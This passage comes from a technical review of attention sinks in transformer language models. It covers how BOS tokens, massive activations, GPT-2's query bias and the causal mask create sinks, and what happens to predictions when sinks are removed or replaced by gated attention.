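- Layer 0: 32 × 89.40 − 31 × 92.28 = 0.12%
- Layer 1: 31 × 92.28 − 30 × 95.35 = 0.18%

Rounding in the published averages could shift each result by about 0.3 points, so the last two are indistinguishable from zero. The same calculation for two smaller Llama models, with 16 and 28 layers, gives a similar picture:

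| Model | First token | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average of later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BOS | 37% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS | 64% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Text | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BOS | 78% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Text | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

When the BOS token is missing, the sink disappears from layers 0 and 1 and returns in full in layer 2. In these models, the earliest attention to the start of the sequence therefore depends on a learned token, while the later sink depends on a token being in first position. This does not hold for every model with a BOS token. Mistral-7B loses nearly all of its sink when BOS is missing.

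Removing BOS also raised the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.66 to 2.79. This increase can't be attributed to the first two layers, because removing BOS takes away a token from the input as well as the early attention to it, and changes what the later layers receive at the first position.

### Why layer 0 needs a marker

The architecture explains most of the result for layer 0. Llama uses RoPE, so attention scores in the first layer depend only on the two tokens and the distance between them. A word at the start of the text therefore gets the same score as it would anywhere else at the same distance. A head can distinguish the start only if the same token is always there, as BOS is. Otherwise it would have to give higher scores to distant tokens in general, and it would attend mainly to the first token only when the text happened to be the right length.

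In layer 0, the causal mask forces the first position to attend only to itself, while every other position can mix in information from earlier ones. Unlike layer 0, layer 1 could in principle use this difference to identify the first position, but in the Llama models it apparently does not do so strongly enough to create a sink without BOS. According to Peng and colleagues, the circuit that marks the first position is complete only after the MLP of layer 1, which fits the sink's sudden return in layer 2.

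This reasoning also changes the meaning of Xu's zeros. Xu describes the test sequences as random tokens and does not mention BOS, and Peng and colleagues note that Pythia does not use BOS as a first token. Although Xu labels the class "first-token / BOS", it refers to whatever token comes first. Xu's results should therefore be compared with those for Llama without BOS, and the two studies agree on that comparison. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all use RoPE, so a zero in layer 0 is almost inevitable when the first token is random. The zero in layer 1 is more informative because the architecture does not require it.

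Another experiment shows that transformers can form a sink in layer 1 without this circuit. Peng and colleagues trained a 24-layer model in which 16 coordinates of the residual stream were reserved for the first position and the rest for all other positions, which made the first position recognisable from the outset. The published averages imply a sink in essentially 100% of heads in layer 1, but still in none in layer 0.

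BOS makes attention to the boundary possible in layer 0, but a model has to learn to use it, so a marker does not always produce an early sink. The ordinary 24-layer model in the same experiments was also trained with BOS, on about 100 billion tokens. Its averages are 85.57% over all layers, 89.29% without layer 0 and 93.35% without layers 0 and 1, which implies 0% for each of those two layers. Llama 3 was trained on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens, but it also differs in other ways, and no experiment has isolated the cause of the difference.

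### Length and threshold

The two studies use different tests to count heads that favor the first token. Xu used 256 tokens and required the first token to get about 30 times its even share of attention. Peng and colleagues used at most 64 tokens and required a score of 0.3. A head can pass one test and fail the other even if its bias toward the first token stays the same.

Suppose a head's exponentiated score is 40 for the first token and 1 for every other token. The first token's weight at the last position is then 40 / (40 + T − 1):

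| Tokens (T) | Weight of the first token | Above 0.3? | Selectivity | At least 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | Yes | 24 | No |
| 256 | 0.14 | No | 35 | Yes |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | No | 38 | Yes |

In longer texts, attention is spread over more tokens, so the weight falls, but it falls more slowly than an even share, which is the weight each token would get if attention were divided equally. A fixed weight is therefore harder to reach in longer texts, while a fixed ratio of weight to even share is slightly easier to reach.

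Measured attention also depends on the attending position. Xu measured attention only from the last token. Peng and colleagues took their measure from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, which averages over all positions that can attend to the first token. The causal mask raises this average even when all scores are equal. In a 64-token text, the first token would then get an attention weight of 0.016 from the last position but 0.074 on average. That average is well below 0.3, so the causal mask alone cannot produce the sinks in Llama.

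Differences in length and threshold can't explain why Llama's early sinks vanish without BOS, since both were the same with and without it. They matter more for the layers at 0% in the Llama test, which could still contain heads that give the first token a weight of 0.25. Such a head would count under Xu's threshold at 256 tokens, unless another target had a higher selectivity. Both tests also use short inputs, so they don't show how shallow layers divide their attention among whole documents in a long prompt.

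## How early layers create the attention sink seen later

In GPT-2, and in Llama 3 without BOS, the first two layers attend little to the start of the text, but a few layers later most heads attend to it strongly. Within the first few layers, an MLP adds a few very large values to the residual stream at the first position, and these values raise that position's attention score in later layers. When researchers alter the early computation, the later sink shrinks, disappears or moves.

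In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found enormous values, called massive activations, in a wide range of models. Some are 100,000 times larger than other activations. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Their size hardly depends on the input, and attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. GPT-2 and Llama produce them in different ways.

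### GPT-2's position vector and query bias

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest GPT-2 on 100 texts in everyday language, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks, each 40 tokens long. They measured attention to the first position from tokens in the second half of each text, averaged over all heads in the layers where sinks are strong, which are layers 3 to 10 counting from 0 (4 to 11 in the paper's numbering). The first position received an average of 0.563, more than 16 times the 0.034 it would receive if attention were spread evenly.

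GPT-2 adds a learned constant, called a bias, to every query and every key:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q + b_Q

kⱼ = xⱼW_K + b_K

Here xᵢ is the vector that the head receives at position i. The dot product of query and key therefore has four terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) + (xᵢW_Q) · b_K + b_Q · (xⱼW_K) + b_Q · b_K

The first term compares the two positions. The second depends only on i and the fourth is a constant, so both are the same for every j and cancel in the softmax. The third term matters most for the sink:

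Δⱼ = b_Q · (xⱼW_K)

One term in the attention score depends only on the position that receives attention, so it changes that position's score by the same amount for every attending token. In layers 3 to 10, this term is far larger for the first position than for the others. A moderate advantage is enough to create a sink. If 39 of 40 tokens have equal scores and the first token scores 3.9 higher after division by √d, the first token receives about 0.56 of the attention from the last position.

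In layer 0, the query bias has the opposite effect. Kamoda and colleagues found that its product with the position vectors rises along the text and favours recent tokens. What changes in between is the vector at the first position, and Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the change to the MLP of layer 0. They define an effective positional encoding,

EPEⱼ = pⱼ + MLP₀(pⱼ)

which estimates what a position vector contributes to the residual stream once the MLP has processed it. For the first position, most of the 768 coordinates of this vector are near zero, but three of them (138, 378 and 447) lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost all layers, the query bias and the key matrix together put their largest weights on the same three coordinates. The product Δ is therefore large for the first position.

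EPE is defined by passing the position vector through the MLP alone, but the real model first adds the token's embedding to it. Because an MLP is not linear, the two could give different results. The researchers therefore ran the MLP on each embedding with and without the position vector and compared the difference in outputs with EPE. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 at the first position, and the median was above 0.82 at every position. For the whole of layer 0, including attention and normalisation, the median at the first position was 0.76. EPE therefore describes the MLP's effect accurately and the full layer's effect more roughly.

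### Nine changes to the GPT-2 circuit

To test the circuit, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the computation at a time and measured attention to the first position again:

| Change | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
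| Swap the processed position signals of the first two positions | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

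The attention sink in GPT-2 remains without the first token's embedding but disappears without the first position vector. When the second position vector replaces the first, attention to the first position falls to half of what it would be if attention were spread evenly. The sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there.

The swap of processed signals shows where this information has to be. Let m₁ be the output of the layer-0 MLP at the first position, and let û₁ and û₂ be the directions of EPE for the first and second positions. The researchers replaced m₁ with

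m₁ − αû₁ + αû₂, where α = m₁ · û₁

and made the mirror-image change at the second position. This changes the direction of the signal but keeps the size of the exchanged part. Attention to the first position fell to 0.035, almost exactly the even share. According to the paper, moving the signal also moves the sink, although the figures in the table cover only the first position.

The same swap with raw position vectors had almost no effect, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that later layers rely on the processed signal. This control is weaker than it looks because it exchanges only the part of the MLP's output that lies along the raw vector. If that part is small, the swap changes little whichever signal the later layers use.

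Without the query bias, the first position still receives about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The third and fourth terms are then zero and the second still cancels, so the remaining sink must come from the first term, the ordinary comparison of two positions. The bias explains a large part of the sink, but the vector at the first position also scores highly without it. According to the paper, the three components leave some of the sink unexplained. The result for skipping all MLPs is the hardest to interpret because skipping them also disrupts nearly everything else in the model.

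### What sets the first token apart in Llama

Llama models have neither a query bias nor position vectors, so they cannot contain this circuit. RoPE gives the first token its own rotation, but that rotation hardly affects the sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In texts without BOS, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 92.2% to 91.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment left the queries unchanged, so it does not rule out every effect of RoPE.

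The causal mask is a better candidate because it lets the first token attend only to itself. Each head's output at that position is therefore the token's own value vector, while the output at later positions is a blend of several. Peng and colleagues argue that the first two layers of Llama turn this difference into a sink through a mechanism they call the P0-Sink Circuit, after position zero.

They first measured the length of the attention output in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B without BOS. It averages 0.87 at position 0, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. Blending shortens the output because parts of the value vectors that point in different directions cancel. To estimate the effect, they model each value vector as a unit vector with a shared part and an individual part:

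vᵢ = αu + √(1 − α²) sᵢ

The direction u is common to all tokens, and sᵢ is a random direction at right angles to it. If a head blends these vectors with attention weights pᵢ, the expected squared length of the result is

α² + (1 − α²) Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is 1. With α² = 0.45 and even attention to 65 tokens, the length is about 0.68, which matches the measured ratio of 0.59/0.87. Because α² was fitted to that ratio, the match shows only that the model can describe the data.

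The attention output's length changes too gradually across positions to identify the first token by itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is 1.04 at position 0 and 1.03 at position 1. Peng and colleagues' formula also implies that the first token's output varies more in direction from text to text than later outputs do, although they say it is more stable because no other tokens dilute it. Blending cancels what is specific to each token and keeps what the tokens share. With α² = 0.45, two blends of 65 tokens from different texts have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.98, compared with 0.45 for two first-token outputs.

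Measurements in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) agree with the formula. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B sequences of random tokens and measured how much each coordinate of the blended value vectors varied between inputs. In layer 1, the coordinates varied much more at the first position than at later ones. Before the MLPs act, the first token therefore stands out because its individual features have not been averaged away. The stable direction that Peng and colleagues observe emerges over the first two layers, largely through the MLPs.

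### Turning other tokens into sinks

If the lack of blending causes the sink, a token in the middle of a text should become a sink when it can attend only to itself. Li and colleagues confirmed this for token 10 in Llama-2-7B. Kiya and colleagues did the same to the 16th token in five models. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at each position, for 64-token texts without BOS:

| Model | First token | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, attending only to itself |
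|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 4% | 15% |

A further version of this experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that early layers cause the later sink. When Kiya and colleagues isolated the 16th token in only three early layers, they still obtained 90 to 93% of the full effect in all five models. Isolating it in three middle or three late layers had almost no effect. The intervention limited only the information the 16th token could take in and did not directly change the attention other tokens paid to it.

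Mistral is the exception because its sink depends mainly on BOS. Swapping BOS with the 16th token left 64% of Mistral's heads with a sink at BOS's new position and 17% with a sink at the start of the text. The two Llama models had strong sinks in both places. BOS and the first position are therefore separate triggers for a sink.

A token that attends only to itself differs from other tokens both in where its attention goes and in its output, which isn't a mix of different value vectors. Repeated tokens help separate these two differences, because a token can spread its attention over identical copies of itself and still produce the same output as if it attended only to itself. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a repeated word such as "the" receives about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. It also identifies a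 small set of neurons responsible for the unusually long vectors of both. Removing these neurons made the vectors of repeated tokens much shorter.

Kiya and colleagues tested five models on sequences of 64 tokens. When all tokens were the same, Llama-3.2-3B produced massive activations at every position, and attention was spread so widely that no head gave the first token an attention weight above 0.3. When one of the first three tokens differed from the rest, only the tokens up to that point had unblended outputs. A sink then appeared at the first position in 68 to 80% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 42 to 55% in Qwen2-7B and at most 0.6% in Pythia. Unblended output thus explains the sink well in three of the five models, weakly in Mistral and hardly at all in Pythia.

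Li and colleagues tested variation more directly. They took the blended output o of one token and moved it away from the average output μ:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

Increasing λ turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole vector by the same λ did not, which confirms that extra length alone does not create a sink. The sink was much weaker in small models of 152 million parameters trained with an added normalisation step that gives every head's output a standard size at every position. The largest coordinates at the first position also stood out less in these models, which are far smaller than the Llama models in the other experiments.

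### How the MLP amplifies the difference

Neuron 7890 in the layer 1 MLP of Llama-2-7B has exceptionally large weights. Li and colleagues found that it responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. Its output goes almost entirely into a few coordinates, including 2533, one of the two that carry this model's massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how such a neuron can produce such large values. A Llama MLP computes two projections of the same input, applies a non-linear function to one of them and multiplies the two together. For tokens with massive activations, this function changes almost nothing, so the output depends on the square of the input. In an affected coordinate k, it is approximately

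yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)² = λₖ d cos²θ

Here h is the normalised input with d coordinates and length √d, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and θ is the angle between them. The factor λₖ is very large for a few coordinates. The output is proportional to the square of cos θ, so raising the cosine from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the output 25 times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become massive together and keep nearly constant ratios to one another.

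At the first position, the attention layer applies the same linear transformation to every token, and training has shaped this transformation to turn the vector towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations at the first position but rarely did so elsewhere. Most of the remaining tokens were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Periods and line breaks can reach the same state later in a text because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers. This explains the second location that the 2024 study found in LLaMA2-7B.

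In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tested the first position with artificial vectors instead of real tokens. In every direction they tried, a vector produced a massive activation if it was short enough.

The amplification does not always occur in the first two layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* numbers attention and MLP blocks separately. Converted to layers counted from 0, its results are:

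| Model | Number of layers | MLPs that create the massive activations | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 1 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 3 and 4 | 26, 27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 4 | 44–47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 6 | 34, 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 6 | 39 |

Massive activations persist through the middle layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and the additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activations. Near the end, one or more layers largely cancel the activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations also start suddenly in Qwen3-4B, at layer 7 by the paper's count, and that the sink appears in the next layer.

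This sequence describes trained models and is little guide to the order in which they learn its steps. Xu found that sinks tend to appear first in the middle layers during training.

### From a massive activation to a sink

The model normalises each vector before computing attention scores, which reduces the size of any massive activation. Suppose a vector has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1. Its length is about 1,002. RMSNorm, before its learned scaling, divides the vector by this length and multiplies it by √4,096, or 64. The large coordinate becomes 63.9 and each of the others becomes 0.064, so normalisation limits the massive value but also brings the rest of the vector close to zero.

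Nearly all the information about the token is in those other coordinates. After normalisation, the vectors of different first tokens are therefore almost identical, and so are their keys. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues measured a value of 1.26 in coordinate 2533 of the first token after the learned scaling, about 263 times the average size of 0.0048 across coordinates. The token's key is therefore close to a fixed multiple of one row of the key matrix.

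The same massive activation can produce a sink in one head and not in another, because a fixed key becomes a sink only in heads whose queries point towards it. Li and colleagues compared the first token's key with the main direction of each head's query matrix. In heads where the two were closely aligned, almost every token had a positive score for the first position. Sun and colleagues likewise found that ordinary queries lie closer to the fixed key than to other tokens' keys in heads with a sink, but not in heads without one.

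The direction shared by Llama's queries has an effect similar to the query bias in GPT-2. In both models, the first position has a nearly constant key, and a component common to most queries gives that key a high attention score. This component is an explicit parameter in GPT-2, but in Llama the query matrix has to produce it.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests this last step in a trained model, LLaMA3 8B, by removing only the layer-0 MLP's output at the first token, which was BOS. Normally, 85 to 100% of heads in a layer have a sink at that token. After the change, no heads did at any depth, and the token's vector was at most twice as long as the others. When BOS is present, layer 0 can therefore create the massive activation without layer 1, which is consistent with the almost complete sink that Llama-3.1-8B already has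 in layer 1.

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up massive activations in several stages, and eliminating the effect on the model's representations required removing all of them. In some other models, the sink reportedly persisted after the ablation. A massive activation is thus necessary for the sink in LLaMA3 8B as trained, but not in every model.

### Sinks without massive activations

Retraining shows more clearly that the two phenomena can occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time. A head counted as having a sink if any position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 0.3 of the attention on average:

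| Design | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| Coordinate-by-coordinate squashing instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| 8 coordinates per head instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 |
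| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three models with altered normalisation have almost as many sinks as the standard model, or more, although their largest activations are 7 to 41 times smaller. The squashing function treats each coordinate separately, so one huge value cannot shrink all the others to near zero. The first token is still the sink in the model that uses this function, so training must have produced another way to mark it. Ngnawé and colleagues likewise report that some models that process both images and text form sinks on image tokens without massive activations.

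The last model in the table shows the reverse pattern. Its activation is ten times larger than the standard model's, but it has far fewer sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads make predictions from short contexts. A weakness of the comparison is that sinks are measured on 64-token texts, while this model received no training signal at such early positions. Its heads may behave differently at the lengths it was trained for.

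The gate multiplies each head's output by a number that the model computes from the current vector, so a head can reduce its output without attending to any particular token. Most sinks disappear with this gate, so they may form because they let a head keep its output small. Gates that did not depend on the current vector left 31 to 44% of heads with a sink.

These results are consistent with the ablation in LLaMA3 8B, because removing a massive activation from a trained model disables the mechanism that training produced, whereas a model trained without massive activations can develop a different one. Ran-Milo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from published evidence that sinks also form in models without query biases, in models without MLPs and in models without positional encodings. A method that removes the sink by changing one of these parts may therefore work in one architecture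 and fail in another.

The sink forms differently in GPT-2 and Llama. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced GPT-2's first position vector, the sink almost vanished, even though the first token could still attend only to itself. Attention output that isn't mixed with information from other tokens is enough to create a sink in several RoPE models, but not in GPT-2. In both kinds of model, changes to early computation affect where later heads attend. The interventions on these trained models measured only attention weights and vector lengths, so they don't establish whether the sink affects the words a model predicts.

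## What happens to the output when the attention sink is removed

Removing the attention sink from a trained language model can ruin its predictions, barely change them or slightly improve them. The effect depends on how the model learned to use the sink. Models that learn another way to reduce the output of their attention heads do at least as well with almost no sink. These findings concern overall prediction quality. There is much less evidence on whether the sink biases a model towards a particular answer, such as the first option in a list.

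### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

The best-known test began as an engineering problem. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In a long conversation the cache keeps growing. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that predictions collapse as soon as the first tokens drop out. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache:

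| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks instead of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that assigns equal probability to five tokens has a perplexity of 5, so the model in the first row can barely predict the next token.

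The first two conditions use the same amount of context and differ only in four tokens, which for most of the book lie thousands of tokens back. The third condition replaces those four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity rises by only 0.20, so the content of the opening words hardly matters. But line breaks were the only substitute tested, so this condition alone doesn't show that any token would work.

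In another comparison, Xiao and colleagues also discarded the start of the text but recomputed all keys and values in the remaining window for every new token. This is slow, but it gives nearly the same perplexity as keeping the first four tokens. The oldest token in the window is now in first position and can attend only to itself, so it can become a new sink. The model therefore doesn't need the start of the text as long as another token can serve as the sink.

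Dropping the sink from the cache damages the output so much because softmax redistributes the sink's share of attention among the remaining tokens. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream then adds a large vector, and this happens in most heads at once.

The damage varies greatly between models. With none of the first tokens in the cache, Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90, and restoring one token lowered it to 12.12. The same change lowered perplexity from 21.62 to 11.95 for Pythia-12B, from 460.29 to 14.99 for MPT-7B, and from 3,359.95 to 11.88 for Llama-2-7B. Restoring four tokens lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 9.59.

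Training can increase a model's dependence on its first tokens without improving the model. Xiao and colleagues trained three models of 160 million parameters each. The standard model had a perplexity of 27.87 without its first tokens and 18.05 with four of them. The second model, trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, had a perplexity of 18.01 with that token alone and 1,235 without it. The third used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, so that a head's weights could sum to less than 1. It still needed the first tokens, and its perplexity without them was 29,214.

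### How a sink limits mixing

These results show that some models depend on a sink, but not why they learn to use one. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from several tokens, and too much blending makes their vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the process to stirring dollops of paint, which swirl at first and end up a single colour.

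Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much the final vector at position j changes when the input vector at an earlier position i changes slightly. They prove an upper bound for a model with L layers:

sensitivity of j to i ≤ Cᴸ Σ (ā₁ · ā₂ · … · ā_L)

The sum runs over all paths by which information can travel from i to j, one step per layer. For a step between two positions, ā is the attention weight between them, summed over the heads. If the step stays at the same position, ā also includes a term for the residual stream. C bounds how much a single layer can amplify a change.

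Suppose every head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token and divides the remaining 0.10 among the others in the same proportions as it would without the sink. Each attention weight between two other positions is then a tenth of what it would be without the sink, and the weight of a path with three such steps is a thousandth. The sink can't relay information about later tokens, because the causal mask keeps that information out of the first position. This calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a token also changes the weights.

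To test the idea, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other positions and layers. It spread much more when the prompt had no BOS token, and the attention maps became smoother. This fits the idea, but the model may rarely have seen input without BOS in training, and the unfamiliar input could make it more sensitive to small changes for other reasons.

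The bound also suggests that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give BOS an average weight above 0.8 is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Depth, width and number of heads all increase across these models, with depth rising from 32 layers to 126. Barbero and colleagues tested context length separately by training models of about 120 million parameters at different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens. The models reached similar losses, but sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and far more common at longer context lengths.

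Sun and colleagues trained a model only on late positions, where over-mixing should be a greater problem, but it formed fewer sinks than the standard model. This is less clear evidence against the over-mixing explanation, because they counted sinks in short texts. Over-mixing remains a plausible reason for sinks in long contexts, but it hasn't been separated from other effects of context length.

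### When removing BOS hurts and when it doesn't

A model's training largely determines what it loses along with BOS. Barbero and colleagues trained further models of 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with different rules for placing the marker:

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always in first position | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
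| BOS always in first position | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, attention only within documents | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| BOS before each document, attention only within documents | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |

The model trained with BOS always in first position fails without it, with perplexity rising from about 15 to about 1,900. The model trained without BOS predicts just as well as this one does with BOS, so the dependence comes from training and brings no visible benefit. In the last model, removing BOS eliminates two fifths of the sinks and raises the loss by only 0.01.

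Peng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.3 performed slightly better when they removed BOS. The share of heads with a sink at position 0 fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, and the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39, a reduction in perplexity of about 5%. The texts had at most 64 tokens, and the paper gives no margin of error. The sink measurement covers only position 0, so a period or line break later in the text could have become the sink instead.

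They then repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the loss on the rest of the text. Copies of the first token also produce unblended outputs (see the previous section), so repetition spreads the sink over several positions.

| Model | BOS once | BOS 8 times | No BOS, first word once | No BOS, first word 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
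| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.44 |

In all three models, repeating BOS does more harm than repeating a word. Peng and colleagues conclude that a sink based on position is more stable than one based on the BOS embedding. A simpler possible explanation is that ordinary text contains repeated words but probably never eight BOS tokens in a row.

Their explanation for Mistral is doubtful. They attribute its reliance on BOS to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so BOS eventually falls out of reach. But according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*, version 0.2, unlike version 0.1, does not use sliding-window attention. Version 0.3 is version 0.2 with a larger vocabulary, according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*. haili-tian, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also noted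 in *sliding_window is null?* that the window setting is 4,096 in version 0.1 and empty in the two later versions. Version 0.3 could have inherited the behaviour if its weights were derived from a model trained with a window, but the model cards don't specify whether they were.

Training with BOS always in first position might explain why Mistral's sink disappears, but it doesn't explain why its predictions hold up, because the small model trained that way lost its sink and its predictions broke down too. Losing the sink at position 0 therefore doesn't determine how much worse the predictions get.

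Removing BOS from the input is different from removing the sink from the cache. Without BOS, the model processes the whole text afresh, and in Llama another token becomes the sink from layer 2 onwards. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the cached keys and values were computed with a sink, but the next token was predicted without it. This may be why performance in the same family of models drops so little in one test and so much in the other.

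### Models trained without a sink

Retraining avoids this problem because the whole network can adapt. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

o′ᵢ = oᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢW_g)

Here xᵢ is the normalised vector at the attending position, W_g is a learned matrix, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The operation ⊙ multiplies each coordinate of the output by its own gate value. A gate value near 0 shrinks that coordinate to almost nothing, whatever the attention weights are.

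The researchers compared several versions of the gate in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Design | Attention to first token | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate gate for each coordinate | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate values shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
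| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same gate values for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gate values never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The two models with almost no sink have the lowest perplexities. Extra capacity doesn't explain this. One gate value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, while adding 201 million parameters as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

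Losing the sink isn't the main reason that gating lowers perplexity. The model with shared gate values gives 30.1% of its attention to the first token, yet it achieves 85% of the best gate's reduction in perplexity. When the gate can't fall below 0.5, the sink stays nearly intact and the model still achieves almost half of the reduction. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that the gate adds between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear operation.

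Peng and colleagues provide a more direct comparison of models with and without sinks. They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. One had a gate, and another had the reserved coordinates for the first position that the report described earlier, which strengthen the sink. At the lowest of three learning rates, the results were:

| Design | Heads with a sink | Average accuracy on five tests |
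|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.11% | 52.26% |
| Gate | 0.51% | 54.55% |
| Reserved coordinates | 71.27% | 54.60% |

At the two higher learning rates, the gated model and the model with reserved coordinates again differed by no more than 0.03 points. At this scale, a model can do equally well with many sinks or with almost none.

Gated models perform much better than standard ones when researchers extend the context beyond its training length. Qiu and colleagues trained a standard and a gated model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens and then adapted them to contexts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the standard model scored 79.50 on RULER, a test of long-context skills, and the gated model scored 79.77. The researchers then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes the rotations in RoPE. At the new limit, the standard model scored 31.65 and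 the gated model 58.82. The extension also lowered the scores at 32,000 tokens, to 37.94 for the standard model and 72.88 for the gated one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink in the standard model can't adjust to the changed rotations, but they haven't tested this explanation separately from the gate's other effects.

### An off switch or a shared signal

The gate experiments support the view that the sink works as an off switch for a head's output, because most heads stop using it once a gate can do the same job. The sink nearly disappears only when the gate depends on the attending token, differs between heads and can approach 0. A gate on the value vectors can't reduce the output for one attending token while leaving it unchanged for another, and much of the sink remains in the model with this gate.

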